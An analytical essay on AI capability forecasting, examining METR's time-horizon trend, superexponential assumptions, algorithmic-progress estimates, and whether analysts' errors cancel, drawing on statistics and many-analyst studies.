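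The group also kept the superexponential curve and thought it should have given that curve more than 45%. One argument was that AI will eventually surpass people at coding tasks of every length, which would probably give it an infinite time horizon. If it gets there with a finite amount of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a good argument that a superexponential stretch is plausible, but it doesn't establish when the stretch would begin, and a forecast for the next few years depends on that timing.

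Another argument was that long tasks rely on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks might therefore take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. titotal replied that, on this curve, AI would go from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks of ordinary development. An AI working 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years to finish a thousand-year task, so it is hard to see what could improve that much in five weeks.

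Lifland also tested the curve against his own intuitions by estimating how difficult successive doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied for it. They suggested that doublings would become substantially easier once tasks took weeks or months, and that the group's curve bent too much at shorter task lengths. He tried other curves but found none that was better and similarly simple.

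The group's stronger answer was that the nanosecond test is unfair because it changes only the starting horizon. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time.

The forecasters were right that judgement is unavoidable, since extending a straight line is a judgement too. But titotal's objection to the specific curve still holds, because nothing in the data or the arguments favours a 10% reduction over a 5% one. With 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45.

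### What changed in December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the two earlier versions with a single model. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three to five years later than theirs, largely because it assumed smaller gains in research speed before that point. The group has since moved its forecast earlier again.

The new model kept the superexponential option but tied it to effective compute instead of time. Each doubling of the horizon requires *d* times as many orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) of effective compute as the one before. If *d* is 1 and effective compute grows steadily, horizons grow exponentially. The group's median estimate was 0.92, meaning that each doubling requires 8% fewer orders of magnitude than the one before.

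The table shows how much this number matters in a simple case where effective compute grows by a constant factor each year and the next doubling of the horizon takes four months. It gives the months needed for five doublings, which would take a horizon from 8 hours to 256 hours, and for 15 doublings, which would take it to about 130 work-years.

| Value of *d* | Five doublings | Fifteen doublings |
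|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 16 months | 32 months |
| 0.92 | 17 months | 36 months |
| 1.00 | 20 months | 60 months |
| 1.05 | 22 months | 86 months |

Across the whole range of values, the answer changes by only six months for a nearby milestone but by four and a half years for the distant one. The curve's effect therefore depends on where the forecaster sets the threshold, and the original *AI 2027* forecasters chose thresholds ranging from six weeks to ten years.

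In the full model, the setting *d* can delay the arrival of an automated coder by about two decades. Thomas Kwa, who reported this in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), suspected that time horizons were too poorly defined for anyone to determine *d*. He preferred more direct measures, such as how much AI already speeds up research.

Kwa built an alternative model with 8 parameters instead of 33, and without time horizons or superexponential growth. Kwa assumed that the share of AI research that AI can automate follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. The median date for 99% automation was in 2032, so a forecast can give a date in the early 2030s without superexponential growth.

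The date in Kwa's model depends most on his assumptions about how quickly extra effective compute turns into automation and how fast further improvements in algorithms become harder to find. He described the inputs as "basically educated guesses" and thought it probably wasn't feasible to test the model on earlier years, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

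## How separate choices combine in a forecast date

In METR's forecast, doubling the estimated doubling time delays one-month AI (a model with a time horizon of 167 working hours) by 4.8 years, while halving the latest model's time horizon delays it by only seven months. The combined effect of several choices on a date depends on which of these numbers they affect, whether they move the date in the same direction, and whether one choice changes the effect of another.

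### From a trend to a date

If time horizons grow exponentially, they reach a target *H* on the date

$$T = t_0 + D \times \log_2\frac{H}{h_0}$$

Here $t_0$ is the starting date, $h_0$ is the horizon on that date and *D* is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come.

In one example, Kwa and colleagues started from o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes when OpenAI released it in December 2024. The target of 167 hours is 257 times as long, or about eight doublings. They used a doubling time of 218 days, slightly longer than their headline figure of 207. Eight doublings then take 4.8 years, so the target is reached in September 2029.

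If o1's true horizon was half as long, the trend needs one more doubling, which adds 218 days, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time is twice as long, each of the eight doublings takes another 218 days, which adds 4.8 years in total. Only a 256-fold overestimate of o1's horizon would cause the same delay. A tenfold overestimate would add 3.3 doublings, or two years.

Small errors in the doubling time can therefore matter as much as large errors in the level. ErnestScribbler found doubling times much more robust than levels, but in METR's example, changing the doubling time by 10% moves the date by about six months, while changing the level by a factor of 2.3 moves it by only about nine months.

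The level matters relatively more as models approach the target. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, 3.8 doublings short of one month. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Ajeya Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. At 131 days per doubling, METR's estimate for the trend since 2023, the two ends of that interval give dates almost 16 months apart.

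The analyst also has to choose which model to start from. With a doubling time of 207 days, starting from o1 gives a forecast date of June 2029. Starting from o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, gives December 2028. Starting from the height of the fitted line avoids choosing a single model, but an error in the newest score still affects the date through both the line's height and its slope.

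Suppose five models come out a year apart, horizons double twice a year and the target is eight doublings above the last model. The target is then four years away from the last model. If an analyst overestimates the last model's horizon by a factor of two, the fitted line ends 0.6 of a doubling too high and rises by 2.2 doublings a year instead of 2. The forecast wait falls to 7.4/2.2, or about 3.4 years.

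The formula also assumes that every doubling takes equally long, but Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings between 2 and 30 minutes were unusually easy. In METR's example, the last two and a half of the eight doublings are beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the 2025 suite. Those doublings could be faster or slower than the earlier ones.

### Adding up choices that multiply

Many choices, such as whether to count people's failed attempts, multiply an estimate by some factor. When several factors multiply, their logarithms add:

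$$\log(f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_k) = \log f_1 + \log f_2 + \cdots + \log f_k$$

Suppose an analyst makes five choices, and each is equally likely to multiply the estimate by 1.2 or divide it by 1.2. If the choices are independent, there are 32 equally likely combinations. The estimate is off by a factor of 1.2 in 20 of them, 1.7 in ten and 2.5 in two. Most of the errors usually cancel, but an odd number of equal-sized errors can't cancel completely.

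The typical size of the total, on the logarithmic scale, is

$$S = s\sqrt{k + k(k-1)r}$$

Here *k* is the number of choices, *s* is the size of each one's effect (log 1.2, or 0.18 with natural logarithms) and *r* is the correlation between any two effects. The formula comes from squaring the sum of the effects. This gives the squares of the *k* effects, which average *s*², and *k*(*k* − 1) products of two different effects, which average *rs*². The square root of their total is the typical size of the sum, and taking the exponential converts it from a logarithm back into a factor.

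When the correlation *r* is zero, two choices are as likely to point in opposite directions as in the same one. Correlated errors tend to point the same way because they share a cause, so *r* is positive. In this example, any two choices point the same way 65% of the time when *r* is 0.3. The table applies the results to METR's example, where the original wait is 4.8 years.

| Correlation | Typical net factor | Change in date if the choices affect the level | Wait if they affect the doubling time |
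|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 4 months | 3.2 or 7.2 years |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 6 months | 2.6 or 8.8 years |
| 1 (all aligned) | 2.5 | 9 months | 1.9 or 11.9 years |

Correlation matters more when there are more choices. With 20 choices of the same size, the typical net factor is 2.3 if they are independent, but 8.2 with a correlation of 0.3. If all 20 point the same way, it is 38. For large *k*, the total grows only with the square root of *k* if the choices are independent, but eventually grows almost in proportion to *k* with any fixed positive correlation. How strongly analysts' errors are correlated in practice is an empirical question.

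The formula assumes that all the choices matter equally, which is often untrue. On METR's revised tasks, moving the start of the trend from 2019 to 2024 changes the doubling time by a factor of 2.2. Adding four independent choices that each change it by 10% raises the typical net factor only to about 2.3. Settling the four small choices therefore helps little while the start date is still open.

### When one choice changes the effect of another

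Adding logarithms works only if each choice has the same effect regardless of the others. When one choice changes the effect of another, the two interact. METR's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 provides an example with three choices: whether to use all tasks or only private ones, whether to give every model's curve the same steepness, and whether to correct for noise in the human times. The table shows the 50% horizon for all eight combinations. The two uncorrected figures for shared steepness are calculated from METR's percentage changes.

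| Tasks | Curve | Without noise correction | With noise correction | Effect of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Usual | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | −36% |
| All | Shared steepness | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | −6% |
| Private only | Usual | 7.2 hours | 5.3 hours | −26% |
| Private only | Shared steepness | 5.8 hours | 5.6 hours | −3% |

METR's official estimate of the horizon is 12 hours. An analyst who tested the three changes separately and multiplied their effects would expect it to fall to 3.2 hours. Making all three changes together gives 5.6 hours.

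One choice can even reverse the direction of another's effect. Sharing the steepness lowers the horizon by 30% in the first pair of uncorrected figures, but raises it slightly once METR corrects for noise. The noise correction is very uncertain, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, all eight results come from the same test runs, and the official estimate is the highest of them.

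Testing choices separately can also make an important one look harmless. METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks cut the doubling times since 2023 and since 2024 by about a fifth, but didn't change the doubling time since 2019. An analyst who checked only the period since 2019 might have concluded that the choice of tasks didn't matter.

The change was hard to see in the long trend partly because both versions used the same old estimates for the three earliest models, which strongly influence the trend's slope. METR noted that the straight line fitted slightly less well afterwards.

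Some choices interact because the arrival formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings left. The same change in the starting horizon therefore moves the arrival date further when growth is slow. The next table combines the highest and lowest horizons for Opus 4.6 with METR's three doubling times and shows when each combination reaches one month, starting from the model's release in early February 2026.

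| Doubling time | Starting from 12.0 hours | Starting from 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | February 2028 | October 2028 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 | April 2027 |

The lower horizon delays the date by seven and a half months on the slowest trend and by three and a half on the fastest. If an analyst starts from February 2028 and tests the two changes separately, switching to the fastest trend brings the date forward by 410 days, and switching to the lower horizon pushes it back by 230. Adding these effects gives August 2027, four months later than the April 2027 date that results from making both changes together.

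These dates are only illustrations, because newer models have overtaken Opus 4.6 and the table keeps the three doubling times fixed. In a full reanalysis, changing the scoring method would also change the slope. If this lowered the newest models' horizons the most, it would lengthen the doubling time, and both effects would make the forecast date later.

Kwa and colleagues mostly tested their choices one at a time. They tried using the fastest or slowest successful human time for each task, dropping the machine-learning research tasks, and dating models by estimated training date instead of release date. They ran these checks on a slightly different version of the analysis from the final one. Testing choices one at a time can identify those that matter on their own, and it takes few runs. Ten choices with two options each require 11 runs, compared with 1,024 for every combination. A sensible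 compromise is to test the most influential choices together, especially those that affect the same part of the curve.

### Errors that are symmetric on only one scale

Errors of equal size in opposite directions can cancel on one scale and leave a bias on another. Suppose one analyst estimates a doubling time of 4 months and another estimates 8. The average is 6 months. But the same estimates equal growth rates of 3 and 1.5 doublings a year, which average 2.25, or one doubling every 5.3 months.

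If the true rate is 2.25 doublings a year, the two analysts are each off by 0.75, in opposite directions. Averaging their growth rates then gives the right answer, while averaging their doubling times gives growth that is too slow. If the true doubling time is 6 months, averaging the doubling times is right and averaging the growth rates gives growth that is too fast. Anyone combining the estimates has to decide on which scale errors are likely to be symmetric.

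The same problem arises when someone combines whole forecasts. A horizon of one hour today reaches 167 hours after 29.5 months with the faster doubling time and after 59 months with the slower one. Averaging these two waits gives 44 months, while averaging the growth rates gives 39 months. Averaging the two predicted horizons at each date gives only 33 months, because the faster forecast soon accounts for most of the average.

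Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was a similar compromise between the long-run trend and possibly faster recent growth. If the slower forecast is 20 hours and the faster one is the 110 hours implied by METR's trend since 2024, her figure gives the faster one 11% of the weight in an average of logarithms, but only 4% in an average of hours.

The scale hardly matters when the estimates are close together. If two growth rates are 10% above and below their average, the two ways of averaging give doubling times that differ by 1%. The difference is 12.5% in the example of 4 and 8 months. It is even larger for METR's windows, where averaging the doubling times of 89 and 196 days gives 143 days, while averaging the growth rates gives 122. This difference moves the date of one-month AI by two and a half months if the forecast starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon.

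Reporting the median of many estimates reduces the problem. Changing from growth rates to doubling times reverses the order of the estimates but leaves the same one in the middle. With only two estimates there is no middle one, so the analyst still has to choose a scale.

### METR's sensitivity analysis

Kwa and colleagues also measured directly how much the date of one-month AI varied. For each source of uncertainty they altered the data at random 10,000 times, recalculated the date each time and plotted the spread of results. They covered these sources:

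- **Tasks, runs and models.** Three separate rows of the chart show the effects of having a limited set of tasks, random variation between a model's attempts, and a limited number of models.
- **Weighting and regularization.** This row uses ten combinations of settings, with and without reduced weight for large task families, and with different strengths of the penalty on steep curves.
- **Noise in human times.** This row multiplies every task's length by a random factor, based on how much people's times varied.
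- **The recent trend.** The analysis also gives dates based only on models from 2024 and 2025.

The 80% range around the central estimate of mid-2029 was about two years wide. The paper's discussion gives the range as mid-2028 to mid-2030, but its introduction gives the later end as mid-2031. Mid-2030 fits the stated width better. It is also closer to the result of the arrival formula, which gives July 2028 and March 2030 when it starts from o1 and uses doubling times of 166 and 240 days, the two ends of METR's 95% interval.

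Using only the 2024–2025 trend moved about half of the probability into late 2026 and 2027. Those dates are before the main 80% range starts, so the range doesn't cover the result of choosing the shorter window.

Noise in the human times had very little effect, as one of the paper's main authors repeated for METR in January 2026. The analysis gave each task an independent error, and many such errors partly cancel. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, but the METR researcher argued that even this wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

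That argument is mostly right, but the effect on the date could be noticeable. Suppose METR overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of three but got the shortest right, with the error growing steadily on a logarithmic scale. The true doubling time would then be about 14% longer than the measured one. Over eight doublings, the longer doubling time alone would delay one-month AI by about eight months.

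The same researcher gave GPT-2's time horizon as an example of a level that hardly matters, saying the slope is similar whether it was half a second or three seconds. On a line through only GPT-2 and o3, the horizon would double every 165 days with the half-second value and every 203 days with the three-second value. Fitting all 12 frontier models reduces this difference, but GPT-2 has a lot of leverage because it is the oldest of them.

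A sensitivity analysis also covers only the options its designers think of. Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on steep curves from 0.01 to 0.2 but never set it to zero. METR later decided the penalty was a mistake.

Kwa and colleagues warned that systematic biases and other methods might affect the forecast more than the changes they tested. Their analysis did not account for the possibility that AI does worse on real work, which often lacks automatic scoring and involves other people, limited resources and changing conditions. It also left out future changes in the trend. They expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat, and thought training models to carry out long chains of actions was more likely to speed it up.

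They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining wait for one-month AI. Claude Mythos Preview may already have a horizon that long. If research does speed up at that point, the doubling time will change partway through the forecast, and the arrival formula will need a separate term for each period of growth.

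## The argument that choices cancel, premise by premise

Suppose a forecaster makes nine choices, and each makes the estimate either too high or too low by a factor of two. If all nine errors are in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 512. But if each error is as likely to be high as low, most of them cancel and the typical net error is a factor of eight. This is the main reason to think analysts' choices matter less than a long list of them suggests. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on premises that are often false in AI forecasting.

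### The argument at its strongest

The argument has five premises:

- The forecast rests on many choices.
- Each choice is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low.
- The errors are nearly independent, so knowing one doesn't help anyone predict another.
- No choice matters much more than the rest.
- The effects add up on the scale that the forecaster reports.

If all these premises are true, the net error will usually be far smaller than the worst case. Nine independent errors will all point the same way in only one forecast in 256. A critic who lists 40 questionable choices therefore hasn't shown that a forecast is worthless, even if every choice is somewhat wrong.

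The premises don't imply that extra choices make a forecast more accurate, because the errors within a single study add up. The typical net error grows with each extra choice, though more slowly than the worst-case error.

Averaging separate studies reduces error. If nine independent studies are each typically off by a factor of eight, their geometric mean is typically off by a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, adding up *k* independent errors within one forecast multiplies the typical error by √*k*, while averaging *n* independent studies divides it by √*n*. Evidence that averages of many forecasts are accurate therefore doesn't show that the errors inside one forecast are small.

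### What Fermi estimates show

A Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, breaks an unknown quantity into factors that are easier to guess and multiplies them. Sempere (2022), in *Introduction to Fermi estimates*, sketched a proof that this beats guessing the answer directly. The proof assumes that the guesses are independent, that they centre on the right values and that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the logarithm of each factor has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the logarithm of the product of *n* factors has mean *nm* and standard deviation √*n* × *s*. The ratio of the two is

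$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,s}{n\,m} = \frac{s}{m\sqrt{n}}$$

The typical error, √*n* × *s*, grows with *n*, but the logarithm of the answer grows faster, so the ratio of the two shrinks towards zero. A forecaster usually wants to know whether an answer is within a factor of two of the truth, and this ratio doesn't help with that. It also depends on the units, since counting people in thousands lowers the logarithm and leaves the error unchanged.

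Sempere's conclusion still holds if smaller pieces come with proportionally smaller errors, a condition the proof includes. Suppose a direct guess is typically off by a factor of 16. If someone splits the question into four factors and gets each one right to within a factor of two, the product is typically off by only a factor of four. If each factor is off by a factor of four, the product is typically off by 16 again, and splitting the question has gained nothing. Splitting helps when the pieces are easier to estimate than the whole. Analyst choices don't work like that, because deciding how to treat outliers doesn't make it easier to decide when a trend should start.

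One of Sempere's own examples shows that extra steps can make an estimate worse. Sempere first estimated how many people in the UK had covid in August 2022 by multiplying the population by a guessed infection rate, which gave between 67,000 and 3.4 million. As a check, Sempere worked backwards from daily deaths, guessing how many deaths went unreported, how often the disease killed people and how long infections lasted, which gave between 30,000 and 680,000. The official survey estimate was 1.3 million, which is within the first range but well above the second.

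*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reports a controlled test in which 280 people estimated ten quantities, some directly and some by estimating components and combining them. Direct estimates of the annual number of US car accidents were typically off by a factor of 93, compared with 1.9 for estimates built from components. Splitting the problem helped with five of the six largest quantities. The median improvement for these six was about fourfold, calculated by dividing the error ratio for direct estimates by the ratio for component-based ones. MacGregor and Armstrong reported a gain of roughly 20-fold because they subtracted one ratio from the other.

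For three of the four smaller quantities, splitting them into parts made the estimates worse. The typical error for yearly immigration from Argentina rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. People disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total, and their errors weren't independent. MacGregor and Armstrong had warned that positively correlated errors "can be explosive", since multiplying two 20% overestimates produces a 44% overestimate.

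### What averaging forecasts can do

The evidence for averaging whole forecasts is much stronger. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works and called the results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts improves accuracy. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, reached the same conclusion after another three decades of research. They also found that elaborate weighting schemes rarely beat a simple average by much, if at all.

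The social scientist Scott Page gives a mathematical reason for this. His diversity prediction theorem, as stated in Page's *Leveraging Diversity*, is

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

Here *θ* is the truth, $s_i$ is one person's estimate and *c* is the average of all *n* estimates. The squared error of the average equals the individuals' average squared error minus the diversity of their estimates. In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition. In Page's version of the figures, the equation is 0.6 = 2,956.0 − 2,955.4. The average guess missed by less than a pound, while a typical individual missed by about 54 pounds.

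The theorem is true of any set of numbers. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) adds that, under many other measures of error, the average still does better than an estimate picked at random. But this guarantees little about how accurate the average is. Suppose three forecasters predict a milestone in 2029, 2031 and 2033. If it arrives in 2031, the average is exactly right and the equation is 0 = 2.7 − 2.7. If it arrives in 2041, the average is ten years off and the equation is 100 = 102.7 − 2.7. The diversity is 2.7 in both cases because it depends only on how far apart the forecasts are, so an error that all the forecasters share doesn't affect it.

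Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly objected in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* that Page had only rearranged a standard statistical identity, and that the identity gives people no general reason to defer to the majority.

### The limit set by correlation

The same slides by Page include a formula that shows what averaging can and can't remove:

$$\text{expected squared error} = B^2 + \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\mathrm{Cov}$$

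*B* is the average bias of the forecasts, Var is their average variance, and Cov is the average covariance between pairs of forecasts, which measures how much their errors move together. Only the variance term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The bias stays the same however many forecasts go into the average.

Now suppose there is no bias, every forecast has a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*. The covariance is then *rs*², and the variance of the average becomes

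$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With a very large number of forecasts, only *rs*² remains. If *r* is 0.5, the typical error of the average is at least √0.5, or about 71%, of a single forecast's error, so averaging can cut the error by at most about 29%. The table shows the cut for other cases.

| Correlation between errors | 2 forecasts | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
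| 0 | 29% | 55% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 34% | 42% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 28% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

A correlation of 0.5 isn't extreme, since it arises whenever the error that all the forecasts share is as large as the error specific to each one. An unlimited number of such forecasts contains only as much information as two independent ones, and at a correlation of 0.9 it contains only as much as 1.1 independent forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied limits of this kind and found them "remarkably low".

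Real forecasts can be more correlated than that. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, compared four leading models' forecasts of US gross national product from 1971 to 1982. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. For forecasts of nominal growth one quarter ahead, the average correlation was 0.86. At that correlation, the formula implies that averaging all four forecasts cuts the typical error by about 5%. The published errors show about the same reduction.

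Averaging was still a good policy because it did about as well as the better models, and nobody had to know in advance which those were. Choosing weights to exploit the correlations could produce very bad forecasts. In one case, the four models forecast growth between 3.3% and 8.5%, but the weighted combination forecast −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%.

Wang and colleagues note that errors cancel best when forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth, but that this rarely happens because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) gives the usual advice, which is to combine methods that "differ substantially" and draw on different sources. Fitting a sixth curve to METR's time horizons doesn't add much by that standard.

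### Three ways the premises fail

Moss's four fitted curves, Ge and colleagues' S-curve and the AI Futures Project's models all use METR's time horizons. If METR's human times are too long for the longest tasks, all these forecasts contain the error. Ten reanalyses of the same data would not remove it, and their agreement might make the result look more trustworthy. A shared default may also be more likely to err in one direction than the other. In METR's own audit, for example, most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models.

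Cancellation also fails when one choice affects the result much more than the rest. Sempere estimated the membership of the Chinese Communist Party by multiplying a population of one billion by a guess that 0.5 to 3% of people belonged. This gave 5 to 30 million, but the true figure is nearly 100 million, so the geometric midpoint of the range is too low by a factor of about eight. Rounding the population down from 1.4 billion explains a factor of 1.4, and nearly all the rest comes from the guess about membership. No ordinary error in the population figure could have offset that guess. Similarly, in AI forecasts, the start date of METR's trend changes the doubling time far more than most other choices do.

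Analysts also tend to stop looking for mistakes once the answer looks sensible. Suppose a method is equally likely to give 2030, 2034 or 2038, and the right answer is 2034. Analysts who get 2030 think it looks too early, so they change a defensible choice and accept the new result, which is again equally likely to be any of the three dates. Analysts who get 2034 or 2038 publish straight away. The average published date is then 16 months too late, and adding more studies doesn't fix it. The published dates are also closer together than the original results, so the forecasters agree more even though their average is less accurate. This can happen even if every analyst is honest and every change is reasonable.

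A sensible total is easy to reach with different estimates of its parts, as a calculation about the small language model nanochat shows. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold reduction over seven years. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this reduction might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering optimisations and 8 from better data. Byrnes offered these numbers only as a quick plausibility check, which they pass, since they multiply to exactly 600. Doubling the factor for algorithms to 10 and halving the factor for data to 4 would give the same total.

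The errors in Byrnes's four factors cancel because the total came from real prices and the factors had to match it. A forecaster has no such total to match, and an answer often looks sensible only because it is close to what other people have published.

Even when the errors are independent and similar in size, their effects on the forecast date may not be symmetric. Overestimating the doubling time by some factor moves the date later by more than underestimating it by the same factor moves it earlier.

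### Estimates of algorithmic progress near 3 times a year

Several estimates have put algorithmic progress at around a factor of three per year. Their agreement would be good evidence for that rate if their errors were independent, since separate mistakes seldom lead to the same wrong number. Byrnes compared three of these estimates. Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means the computation needed halves every six months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of three, or a halving every seven and a half months. According to Byrnes, there are "three totally different stories" behind these similar numbers.

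In Epoch AI's case, Byrnes thought the result came mostly from the method. Some inventions improve efficiency more as models get larger. The main example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM in about 2018. Suppose the Transformer was *N* times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If nobody improved the algorithms between those years and companies simply trained larger Transformers, Epoch AI's method would still show a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or about 39% a year.

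Byrnes suspected that Amodei's figure involved double-counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. It buys more chips, communication between them lowers the speed to 40%, and its engineers bring it back up to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency and also counts the new chips at 60%, it has counted the same gain twice. Byrnes was guessing at what Amodei had included, and admitted being confused about it. A reader pointed out that Amodei had given fourfold only as the current rate. Byrnes softened the wording but still thought Amodei's account implied a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, which seemed far too much.

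Byrnes accepted the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, but it is about the cost of running a model rather than training one. Byrnes thought this cost had fallen mainly because developers train small models on the output of larger ones, so the small ones improve whenever the large ones do.

Byrnes's own estimate was much lower. Apart from the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data, Byrnes thought improvements to the core learning algorithms had probably made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. This estimate excludes better data and later training stages, which Byrnes considered important. It also relies on a second paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which tested only a handful of techniques. A reader objected that the field had produced more than 40, and Gundlach replied that the paper deliberately left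 out techniques invented after the first half of 2023. Another reader doubted that Epoch AI's method had gone wrong in the way Byrnes described, because its data include models of different dates and sizes and could in principle separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger scale. In practice, newer models are so consistently larger that estimates of the two effects are very noisy.

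### Epoch AI's reply

Anson Ho, first author of Epoch AI's 2024 study, took up the same problem soon afterwards in an Epoch AI newsletter, giving his own views and not mentioning Byrnes. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold when training computation rose 30-fold. Extending that pattern to the scale of recent large models gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from the Transformer and the 2022 correction. Ho noted that this extrapolates across five orders of magnitude from small experiments. He still conceded that almost all existing estimates had been misleading about the sources of the gains, and that many of the gains probably came from better data.

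He still maintained that progress is fast. Different methods had all yielded estimates of severalfold gains per year, and he doubted that this was "just a coincidence". He also cited a comparison that doesn't require fitting a trend line to dozens of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold gain per year.

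That is a reasonable defence of "several times a year", but it doesn't support any particular number. In Ho's list, the central estimates of how fast the training computation needed to reach a given level falls are 3, 3, 6, 10, 16 and 20 times a year. These estimates differ almost sevenfold, even though they aim at roughly the same quantity. Over six years, a factor of 3 a year compounds to about 700 and a factor of 20 to 64 million. The figures that agree closely in Byrnes's comparison measure different things.

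The estimates in Ho's list aren't independent either. Three of the six come from one paper, and Ho was also the first author of the study behind one of the others. All six infer progress from existing models, often with poor information about how much computation those models used. None fully captures gains from the later stages of training, which probably makes the estimates too low, but they could all be too high if developers tune their models to the benchmarks. These two errors may partly cancel within each study, but averaging the studies won't remove the remaining error.

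Discarding odd results can also create some of the agreement. Ho set aside two estimates as obviously dubious, one of 30,000 times a year and another of 5¹², or about 240 million. The larger one arose because GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and reached similar performance with about a fifth of the computation. Excluding it makes sense, but an estimate that is much too low, such as 1.2 times a year, wouldn't look absurd, so this kind of filter removes more overestimates than underestimates. Ho's own best guess, including the later stages of training, was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

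Any forecast that relies on effective compute depends on where the algorithmic gains come from. Suppose computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If growth in computation then slows to twofold, a forecaster who treats algorithmic progress as independent of it will expect effective compute to grow sixfold. But if some of the measured algorithmic progress came from training larger models, that progress will slow too. If it drops to twofold, effective compute will grow only fourfold, and the forecast will be too high by a factor of 1.5.

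## Whether analysts err independently: evidence from many-analyst experiments

In a many-analyst study, separate teams answer the same question from the same data, so differences between their results come from the analysts. Three large such studies found wide disagreement. In two of them, on soccer referees and on immigration, analysts' prior beliefs explained little of it. If the disagreement is mostly random, averaging across teams will remove much of it. But an error that every team makes causes no disagreement, so comparing the teams can't reveal it. Newer experiments with AI agents show how such shared errors can arise.

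### Soccer referees, immigration and financial markets

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, had 29 teams examine whether soccer referees gave red cards to dark-skinned players more often than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimates ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds (odds ratios of 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31). Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their prior beliefs, their expertise and other analysts' ratings of their work didn't readily explain the differences in results.

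This spread doesn't show whether the estimates centred on the truth, because the true odds ratio is unknown. If it is 1, meaning referees have no bias, at least 15 of the 29 teams' estimates were too high, and if it is 2, at least 15 were too low.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to trace such differences to their sources. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using survey data from 31 countries. Every team that finished became a co-author regardless of its findings, so nobody had to produce a striking result. Of the 1,253 estimates the teams reported, about a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

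Breznau and colleagues recorded the teams' decisions in detail and used 107 variables to try to explain the results. Research design choices explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and researchers' characteristics, including their expertise and beliefs, explained at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained, which Breznau and colleagues attributed to many small decisions specific to each team. If that is right, averaging across teams should remove much of this variation.

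However, unexplained variation isn't necessarily random. Breznau and colleagues tested pairs of choices as well as single ones, but only 71 teams had numerical results, too few to test many combinations at once. Borjas and Breznau (2026) report in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* that in a later simulation, combinations of several choices explained much of the meaningful variation, although no single choice did.

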